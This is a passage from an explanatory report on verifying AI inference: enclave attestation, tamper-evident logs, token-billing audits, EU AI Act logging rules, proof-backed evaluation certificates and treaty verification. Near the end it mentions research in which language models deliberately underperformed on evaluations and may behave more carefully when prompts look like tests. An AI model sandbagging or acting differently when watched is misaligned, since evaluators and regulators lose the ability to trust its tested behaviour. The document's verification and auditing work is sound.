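Firmware can also contain mistakes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could run an old, vulnerable version of an enclave program, whose reports would still carry valid signatures. Clients and key services must therefore reject outdated versions.

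Some providers have an outside service check the reports. Google Cloud's customers can use Intel Trust Authority, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the same option for customers of the AI company's encrypted hosting product. NCC Group (2025) reviewed one such setup and found that it removed the need for implicit trust in Google. Customers still have to trust Intel, which provides the checking service and may also have made the processor.

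Physical attacks are a bigger problem. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that defeated the protections on Intel and AMD server chips, and both companies replied that such attacks were outside the scope of these products' protections. Security reviews can also exclude such attacks. NCC Group's earlier review of Google's Confidential Space, a product for sharing data inside enclaves, left out attacks with physical access to the processor, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

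### When the adversary owns the data center

Confidential computing was originally meant to protect a customer's data from other people with access to a rented machine. In verification, the party under suspicion may own the building, the machines and the network, and can work on the hardware for months without anyone noticing. A sophisticated attack would probably cost the hosting company more than it could save by falsifying loan scores, but a government hiding a violation of an AI treaty would have far more to gain.

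In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The AViD organizers also doubt that reports from chips inside an adversary's data center would be enough on their own. They discuss several additional defenses, but many aren't ready for large-scale use.

A sealed enclosure around the servers would make the chips harder to reach, or at least leave evidence that someone had tried. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering by monitoring the hardware's physical properties, which may change when an intruder opens or modifies it. These methods help only if the verifier can inspect the enclosure or get the monitoring data without relying on the data center's owner.

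Open hardware reduces the need to trust the chip maker. If the design is public, outsiders can search it for flaws and hidden functions, as Quintus Kilbourn of the company Flashbots proposed at the workshop. They would still need to confirm that the factory built the published design and that nobody swapped the chip on its way to the data center.

Sensors outside the machines would not depend on the chips' own reports. They could, for example, record power use to help distinguish training from inference. They reveal less about secret weights and prompts than access to the machines would, but their measurements are too coarse to show which model produced the applicant's 0.799.

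## Records that can be audited later

A regulator who looks into the applicant's rejection a year later can check the score of 0.799 only if someone recorded the right details when the model ran and nobody could change them afterwards without being detected.

| What the record needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model commitment | The company can show the regulator different weights. |
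| Full input, including hidden prompts, earlier turns and tool results | A hidden instruction may explain the score, and nobody will see it. |
| Full output, including hidden reasoning | The regulator can't compare a second run with the first. |
| Sampling settings and seed | An honest second run may pick different tokens. |
| Software version, type of chip and batch settings | Rounding may move the score across the cutoff. |
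| Time, from a clock the company doesn't control | The company can produce a clean run after a complaint and backdate it. |
| A proof, an attestation report or everything needed to repeat the run | The regulator has only the company's word. |

Storing the data needed to repeat the runs takes much less space than storing proofs. A million applications of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, and the company has to archive the weights only once (140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model in bf16). A million FlashProve proofs would take up about 19 terabytes. But to repeat a run, the regulator also needs the old software and suitable chips, or has to accept results that match only within a tolerance.

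*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes an attestation-based record for funding agencies that score grant applications with AI. Anyone can use the record, together with a list of approved measurements and the chip maker's certificates, to confirm without seeing the model that the enclave loaded the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt. They can also confirm that nobody changed the output, that the system scored the file the applicant submitted, and that the timestamp is earlier than any complaint.

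### What ordinary logs record

Service logs usually contain much less. For example, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock's logging is off by default and covers only calls through one of the service's endpoints. Log entries give the time, the caller, the model's ID, the request, the response and the token counts. They don't include a hash of the weights, a seed chosen by the service or the version of the software that ran the model.

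Like the hazard-analysis tool's log, such a log shows that a call took place but, as noze points out, not which weights produced the output. Even a model ID as specific as "anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0" is only a name. When Anthropic's routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in 2025, entries like these would presumably have looked the same as before.

AWS CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's account, can make later changes to its logs detectable by hashing every log file it delivers. As AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains, it then signs an hourly digest of these hashes, and each digest contains the signature of the previous one. If anyone edits or deletes a log file, the files no longer match the digests. An auditor still has to trust AWS, which writes the log and holds the signing key.

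### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach consider the harder case of a logger that nobody trusts. Auditors ask the logger to prove that individual entries are still in the log and that the log is consistent with what it showed them earlier. The best-known system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a site's owner can spot a false one. It now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). In *RFC 9162*, which specifies the second version of Certificate Transparency, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

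Suppose the hosting company logs its runs this way. It hashes each entry, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
                  /        \
            h1234            h567
            /   \            /  \
         h12     h34      h56    h7
         / \     / \      / \
       h1   h2 h3   h4  h5   h6
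```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and it works like opening one block of any Merkle tree. If the applicant's run is entry 4, the company sends the entry with h3, h12 and h567, and the regulator recomputes the root. For a log with a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the company has only added entries. Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log had three entries, which was H(h12, h3). The company sends h12, h3, h4 and h567. The regulator recomputes the old root from h12 and h3. It then combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h567 to get the new root. Both calculations use h12 and h3, so the company could not match both roots if it had changed entry 2. For a billion entries, a consistency proof contains at most 31 hashes.

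These proofs protect only entries that an outsider's saved root covers. The company can still rewrite anything it logged since it last published a root, and if the regulator's latest root is a month old, the company can delete the past month's entries. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) calls deleting the newest entries a truncation attack. The company could also keep two logs and show one to the lender and the other to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this, so users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. The lender and the regulator can detect the two logs by comparing the roots they received.

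### Runs that never reach the log

A more serious problem is that a log can be authentic but incomplete. If the company ran the application through a cheaper model and never logged the run, every proof would still pass. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states this as a formal result. Leaving out an action doesn't change the signatures or hashes of the other entries, so an auditor who sees only those can't distinguish a company that hid a violation from one that committed none. Proving that a violation occurred is easier, because a single authentic entry can be enough.

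The same paper cites an experiment on AI agents in which researchers left out or invented 28 log entries. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Software can prevent accidental gaps in the records. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a system that approves an agent's action only after it has safely stored the record. A scoring service could likewise hold back each score until it had stored its record. This protects against crashes, but a dishonest company could bypass the software.

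Receipts help more, because people outside the company hold them. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. Anyone with the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, the timestamp is evidence against it. The hosting company could sign a similar receipt for each score, covering hashes of the application and the answer. If the regulator then picked 300 of the lender's receipts at random and asked for the matching entries, it would have a 95% chance of catching a company that had left out 1% of the entries.

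The lender might also want to hide some rejections, so the regulator would do better to collect receipts from applicants. Similarly, *Notarized Agents* (2026) explains that someone who asks a log for every receipt about one person can verify the receipts they get back but can't tell whether any are missing. One of its remedies is to send each receipt to several independent logs, whose operators would all have to collude to hide it.

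Sequence numbers can also reveal missing entries, so a regulator that finds entries 1,041 and 1,043 can ask for 1,042. The numbers have to come from something the company doesn't control. Otherwise, the company could leave a run unnumbered to hide it. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, separate "witness" programs with keys in trusted hardware number every model call, tool call and message between agents. This exposes missing entries only on the channels the witnesses monitor. As with a counter for nonces, numbers that customers can see would also reveal how busy the service is.

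### Capturing traffic and picking runs to repeat

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an independent network tap that hashes all data entering or leaving a data center that serves language models. The verifier receives only the hashes but can later challenge any of them. The data center's operator must then send the matching data to a secure cluster that the verifier trusts, which checks the data without showing them to the verifier.

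The network tap would have to capture all of the traffic, at millions of packets per second, and the operator must not be able to hide much information in that traffic. It would also miss computation that stays inside the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses taps closer to the chips, which would log random samples of the data going into and out of each chip. It finds substantial challenges with every placement, and taps farther from the chips reveal less about the computation.

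Even a complete log may contain false entries, so an auditor also has to repeat some of the runs. Anjay Friedman of RAND led a session at the *AViD Workshop 2026* on how to log inputs and outputs securely for this purpose. After the company has published the root, the auditor should choose runs at random from client receipts or the tap's hashes instead of the company's own log. One sample then tests for both missing and false entries, and either counts as a failure.

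### Counting tokens the customer can't see

Customers of reasoning models also pay for text they can't see. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows an API call with 326 answer tokens and 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens, so the customer could see only about 11% of the tokens it was billed for. A provider could overstate the hidden count or pad the reasoning with filler.

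*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that keeps most of the reasoning secret. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then computes embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with a model the auditor chooses. Each token's fingerprint combines its own embedding with that of its block. The provider hashes the fingerprints into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root.

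If a customer questions the bill, the auditor starts with a random 30% of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider reveals the fingerprints of those tokens, and the auditor checks them against the root. A provider that invented a higher count would have no fingerprints for the extra tokens. To detect filler, the auditor uses two small neural networks to assess whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. If the result looks suspicious, the auditor adds another block, and flags the provider only if no blocks remain and the result is still unfavorable. This protects honest providers from false alarms but also gives dishonest ones several chances to pass.

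CoIn's headline detection rate of up to 94.7% is an average for bills with three fake tokens for every real one, which would quadruple the charge for reasoning. When the provider reused tokens from the prompt, the reasoning or the answer, the average fell to 84.3%. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, CoIn caught 40.1% of cases. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from inflating the bill this little, but 10% of a large company's revenue from reasoning tokens would be a lot of money.

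The method also rejects some honest reasoning. In separate tests, the network that compares blocks with answers rejected about 12% of honest samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks rejected about 17%. A complete audit combines several scores, so these aren't its false-alarm rates. Part of the difficulty is that real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. An honest provider that fails the audit has to reveal its reasoning to clear itself.

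CoIn requires the provider's cooperation, and the auditor can't confirm that the provider computed a block's embedding honestly, because the auditor never sees the whole block. Sun and colleagues also didn't test CoIn against padding that a small language model wrote to suit the question, and such padding might look relevant enough to pass. A proof that covers the token counts, as in FlashProve-Next, would be stronger evidence that the committed model generated the tokens, within the proof's thresholds. Few studies address such problems. Of the 120 in Zhou and colleagues' survey, only 13.3% dealt with service integrity (which includes correct billing), availability and cost, or accountability.

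### Keeping a record and deleting the data

A complete record of the applicant's run includes her income, her debts and perhaps her medical history. Data-protection law may require the company to delete this information, but deleting an entry from an append-only log would break the later proofs.

The company can avoid this conflict by logging only a commitment to each field and storing the field, along with the random string used to make the commitment, elsewhere. To delete the field, it destroys both. The commitment stays in the tree, so every inclusion and consistency proof still works. A plain hash would not hide a field such as income, which has only a few hundred likely values if rounded to the nearest thousand, because someone could hash each value and look for a match.

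Separate commitments also allow selective disclosure. The company can open the score, the time and the model commitment for the applicant while keeping its system prompt secret. It can open the prompt for the regulator, and open incomes and scores, but not names, for a researcher studying discrimination. Each can check that the values they see belong to the original record.

Once the company has deleted the application, nobody can repeat the run from the company's records, so the auditor has to take its sample before the deletion date. If the applicant has kept her application, its random string and her receipt, she can still prove what the company received.

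### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. These logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

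The system's provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, take precedence over both rules and may require earlier deletion.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market before its date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

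Even then, the law will require far less than a regulator needs to check a past run. Article 12 doesn't mention model commitments, seeds or software versions, and it doesn't require a log that reveals changes or an outside party that could notice missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* criticizes the article for not specifying which records, or whose, would settle a claim. Technical standards could still require more under the article's general traceability requirement.

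Responsibility may also fall on a company that doesn't have the information. If the lender builds its scoring system on a hosted model and puts it into service under its own name, the Act may treat the lender as the provider. The lender can log applications and scores, but only the hosting company knows which weights and software produced the scores.

Six months is also too short if a regulator first checks the logs after a year. Banks may have to keep their logs longer, because the Act makes those logs part of the records that financial services law requires. The 2026 amendment allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to retain data, but only for the systems it supervises directly, and an order can't recover data a company has already deleted.

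## From checked outputs to certificates others can rely on

A complete log and a valid proof can show which model and input produced one applicant's score. The court may also want to know whether the model judges loan applications well, which a proof about a single output can't show. For that, an auditor has to test the model on many applications, score its answers and sign the result.

Suppose the auditor uses 1,000 past loans. For each one, the model answers "approve" or "reject". It earns a point if it approves a loan that the borrower repaid or rejects one that the borrower didn't repay. Over n loans, its score is

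S = (1/n) Σᵢ s(f(m, xᵢ), zᵢ),

where xᵢ is the application, zᵢ is what happened to the loan, and s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Proofs or trusted hardware can establish what the model answered, f(m, xᵢ). People choose the rest, including which loans to test and what counts as right.

### What the certificate must contain

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
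| Model commitment | A hash covering the weights, number formats, system prompt and sampling rule | The company can attach the result to another model. |
| Test set | A commitment to the 1,000 applications and outcomes | The company can swap in easier cases. |
| Scoring rule | One point per right answer; anything except "approve" or "reject" counts as wrong | The company can ignore answers it doesn't like. |
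| Result and sampling error | 80.0%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points | Readers may take a lucky result for a real difference. |
| Issuer | The auditor's name and signature | The court doesn't know whom it is trusting. |
| Period of validity | One year from the test | Borrowers and the economy change, but the certificate stays in use. |
| Grounds for revocation | Leaked test cases, a scoring mistake, a flaw in the proof checker or a stolen signing key | A certificate that everyone knows to be wrong still has a valid signature. |

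The sampling error is the usual 95% margin for a proportion, 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/n). Proofs remove doubt about the model's answers on these 1,000 loans, but they don't reduce this margin, which concerns how well the model would do on other loans of the same kind. If only 100 of the loans went to people from the applicant's neighborhood, a score of 80% for that group would have a margin of 7.8 points.

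Revoking a certificate doesn't change its signature, so the issuer also has to publish a list of revoked certificates, and the court has to check that list.

### Changes that void a certificate

If the company trains its model further, the weights get a new commitment. The old certificate still holds for the old model but no longer covers the one in use. Quantizing the model has the same effect, even if the company regards the two versions as the same product. In Zhang and Chu's tests, one model failed a fairness test in 32-bit arithmetic and passed it in an 8-bit service.

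A new system prompt is easier to miss because it leaves the weights unchanged. One added line in Claude Code's prompt lowered an evaluation score by 3%, and a certificate tied only to a hash of the weights would still have appeared to apply. The commitment therefore has to include the system prompt and any instructions the lender adds, so a certificate for the model alone doesn't cover the lender's scoring system.

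Under this rule, a company that edits its prompt every week needs a new test each time. The auditor could reduce the work by testing several configurations in advance and listing them all in the certificate.

### Proofs bundled over a test set

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the first end-to-end demonstration of proof-backed evaluations for many kinds of model. The software converts a model into equations and produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The provider runs the model normally on a public test set, then generates a proof that the model produced each answer. Every proof contains a hash of the secret weights, so a reader can confirm that the same model gave all the answers.

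The provider can package the proofs in several ways. The simplest is to publish them all with the answers, which lets anyone calculate the score. Outsiders can also look for problems that the provider didn't test for, such as a face-recognition model that works much better on white men than on other people. But a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the provider can make one more proof, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. This keeps the answers secret, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for bias. (A third option combines the proofs into one but still reveals the answers, which is mainly useful on blockchains.)

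Proving the score can be harder than proving the answers. For a multiple-choice test, the extra proof only has to show that each answer was compared with the key. For a programming test, it would also have to show that the secret code ran and gave the right results.

So far this shows only that a model with the stated score exists. To connect that model to the live service, South and colleagues let a customer challenge any later answer. The provider must then prove that a model with the same weight hash gives that answer, within a margin for rounding, or fail the challenge. Each challenge covers only one answer, so customers have to challenge a random sample to learn about the rest. The customer, the provider or the loser of the challenge could pay for the proof.

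The costs in 2024 limited the method to very small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Time to check | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 21 kilobytes | 14 megabytes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 kilobytes | 390 megabytes |
| Image generator (second half only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.9 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
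| nanoGPT, a language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 0.7 megabytes | 219 gigabytes |

Proving time depends mostly on how many operations a model performs. nanoGPT has a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but performs four times as many operations, and its proof took about 20 times as long. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token. At this rate, proving 1,000 one-token answers from nanoGPT would take 32 days on one machine, even though the model is about 1/500 the size of the smallest GPT-2. South and colleagues found that memory for the proving key was the tightest limit.

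### Testing a model inside an enclave

In the design above, the provider can see the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, keep both the questions and the weights secret by bringing them together inside trusted hardware. They describe three procedures:

1. Preparation (optional). The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a quantized copy. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes of both versions.
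2. Audit. The provider sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. A signed report ties this result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and goes into a public log.
3. Use. Another enclave gets the audit report from the log and loads the model. It stops if the model's hash doesn't match. A customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed report that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

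The two designs reveal different things to the people involved:

| Party | Bundled proofs | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sees the test questions and customers' prompts | Sees the result but neither the questions nor the prompts |
| Auditor | Sees the score and possibly every answer, but not the weights | Sees the result but not the weights |
| Regulator | Sees what the public sees | Agrees on the test program and questions with the auditor |
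| Public | Sees the test set, the model's general architecture, the score and possibly every answer | Sees hashes and the result |

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. The 4-bit model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of the GPU, but its price table shows that this figure is for the same processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much.

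This overhead figure is mostly out of date. Schnabl and colleagues expected confidential GPUs to reduce it to about fivefold, and throughput losses on such GPUs were 1 to 39% in the 2026 measurements.

In the enclave, the 4-bit model got 51.4% of the questions right on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It got 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random sampling. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, so a certificate that gave only the best of these scores would be misleading. The 16-bit model scored 58.9%, partly because of its higher precision and partly because it had room for longer texts. The preparation step can prove that the 4-bit model is a copy of the 16-bit one, but it doesn't make their scores equal, so a certificate for one should not cover the other.

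Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was also the cloud company. The provider and auditor could repeat the audit on several makers' chips, so that readers could rely on whichever report they trust. But each enclave would hold the weights and the questions, so an attacker could get them by breaking into any one. If researchers find a flaw in a version of the enclave software, the issuer can use the reports to find which audits ran on it and which certificates to revoke.

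### The cost of certifying 1,000 answers

With FlashProve, an auditor could get proofs for the 1,000 loan decisions from a 400-billion-parameter model in an afternoon. Each proof covers one application and its one-token answer, which together fit within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. The estimates below use the rates that 凤凰网 and Pogorelec report.

| Resource | One proof | 1,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|
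| GPU time in batches of 24 | 9.3 seconds | 2.6 hours on one H100 |
| GPU time without batching | 58 seconds | 16 hours on one H100 |
| Storage | 18.78 megabytes | 18.8 gigabytes |
| Checking on 24 threads, one proof after another | 17 seconds | 4.7 hours |

At $3 an hour, the GPU time costs about $8 with batching and $48 without it, not counting the one-time commitment to the weights. Checking could be much faster than the table shows. One thread checks a proof in 21 seconds, so 24 threads checking different proofs might finish in about 15 minutes if the computer had enough memory.

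Checking every token of a reply adds no measurable proving time, so a mathematics test with short worked solutions would take about as long to prove as the loan test. But a model that reasons for thousands of tokens would exceed the limit.

The auditor could also ask for fewer proofs. The company would first publish a commitment to all 1,000 answers, and the auditor would then pick 300 at random to be proved. If the company had falsified ten answers, which could raise its score by at most one percentage point, the auditor would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

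However, checking these proofs requires the confidential loan applications, which the auditor can see but the public can't. The court would therefore rely on the auditor's signature, unless the company also proved the score without revealing the applications.

The certificate also wouldn't apply to a floating-point service with random sampling, which FlashProve doesn't cover.

### How a valid certificate can mislead

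A provider that chooses its own test set can get a good score without faking any answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the provider tests it on 20 sets of 1,000 questions. The best of the 20 scores will be about 82.4% on average, and the provider can have only that score certified. It could also train the model on the questions beforehand. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof-backed result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

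The provider should therefore commit to the model before an independent auditor picks the questions. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for the provider to train on them, but then the public can't judge whether the test is good. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor must agree on the test with a regulator, which would partly make up for this.

Even an honest auditor may have poor data. The lender has repayment records only for loans it made, so the 1,000 past loans leave out everyone it turned down. The model's score on those loans may not apply to people like the applicant.

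The model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Schnabl and colleagues cite research in which language models deliberately did worse on evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability. A model could also act more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. Matching commitments would still correctly show that the same weights ran in both cases. Using test prompts that resemble real requests and checking a sample of live answers for bad behavior both reduce this problem, but neither is guaranteed to work.

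A certificate for 80% accuracy also implies that one decision in five is wrong. The company could give the applicant a valid certificate for the model and a valid proof that the model rejected her, even if she would have repaid. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use an audit report in court to show that an audited model was driving. That would help establish what caused an accident, but a model can pass an audit and still make a mistake on the road.

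Evidence from different stages may also be about different models. A developer could have a valid proof about the training data of one file of weights, a valid safety report about a second file and valid inference proofs about a third, even if each file contained a different model. To connect the evidence, each stage has to start from exactly the commitment that the previous one produced, and any conversion of the weights needs a further proof or report linking the two versions. Schnabl and colleagues' preparation step provides such a link for quantization. Linking the weights to their training is much harder, and without that link nobody can prove that the test questions were absent from the training data.

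### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo test AI models for dangerous abilities. If such an evaluator put the model's commitment in its report, the provider could later prove or attest that a random sample of live answers came from a model with the same commitment. A regulator could then compare the commitment in the report with the one in the proofs or attestations, without seeing the weights. Razzaq's list of Anthropic's proposed uses includes a stricter version, in which regulators ensure that providers serve only approved models.

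FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits, discussed this use with more than 100 researchers and engineers on 17 May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026*, their summary of the event, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It would also help developers find out whether an insider or intruder has changed a model. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, spoke about audits in which the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps its questions secret, as in Attestable Audits. But the organizers wrote that many of the methods weren't ready for large-scale use.

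Ansari gave more specific ratings in September 2026, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS:

| Method | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years | The hardware is available, but none of the four companies offers attested inference through its model API. |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | Requires research, roughly 5 to 10 years | Proofs for frontier models take far too much computation for commercial use. |
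| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research | Only academic designs exist. |
| Evaluation reports | Available now as ordinary reports; signed or provable results require research | Readers have to trust whoever wrote the report. |

A second person independently rated seven of Ansari's 20 methods and agreed on five, so the ratings are informed judgments with some room for disagreement. The ratings are compatible with the workshop's optimism because the workshop considered whether anyone could show which model was running, by any method, while Ansari rated whether large companies had put each method into production.

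Smaller companies are already further along in some areas. In February 2026, Tinfoil introduced Modelwrap, which combines trusted hardware with a commitment to the model's weights, according to 凤凰网. Tinfoil is not one of Ansari's four companies.

FlashProve appeared in November, less than two months after Ansari's paper. Ansari had described earlier demonstrations as limited to small models, but FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters. "Near-term" now seems a fairer rating than 5 to 10 years for occasional proofs of short requests. The 5-to-10-year rating is still reasonable for a busy chat service, given FlashProve's proving overhead and short window.

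### Agreements to limit AI development

The same tools could support an agreement between companies or countries to slow AI development. The workshop's organizers note that OpenAI has said a coordinated slowdown could be beneficial at critical moments, and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down collectively. None of them wants to slow down while competitors continue, so each would need evidence that the others were complying.

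Anthropic presents proofs of inference as one part of a toolkit for checking such limits. A company could prove that its chips had answered a certain number of requests, and inspectors could estimate how much of the chips' time this took. The company would then have to explain the remaining time. This works only if the inspectors know how efficient the company's software is. If the software needs 20% less time than they assume, the company could use the difference for training.

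Training also involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and the developer's software uses the best ones to improve the model. A proof would show that the model generated these answers, but not whether they went to customers or into training. Inspectors would also need evidence of where the outputs went, for instance from network taps.

Other methods could help account for the remaining time. At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed having chips prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it, to help show what a data center is doing. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp of MATS, a research training program, discussed classifying a chip's work from its power use. Researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of how much computation a training run used.

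An agreement could also create certification bodies that every member recognizes, which Ansari points out no country can do alone. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and none of the methods Ansari rated is adequate against a powerful state.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, with current tools, a treaty to pause training would probably require countries to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better verification would let the data centers reopen for permitted work, which would make a treaty less costly and so, in David's view, more likely.
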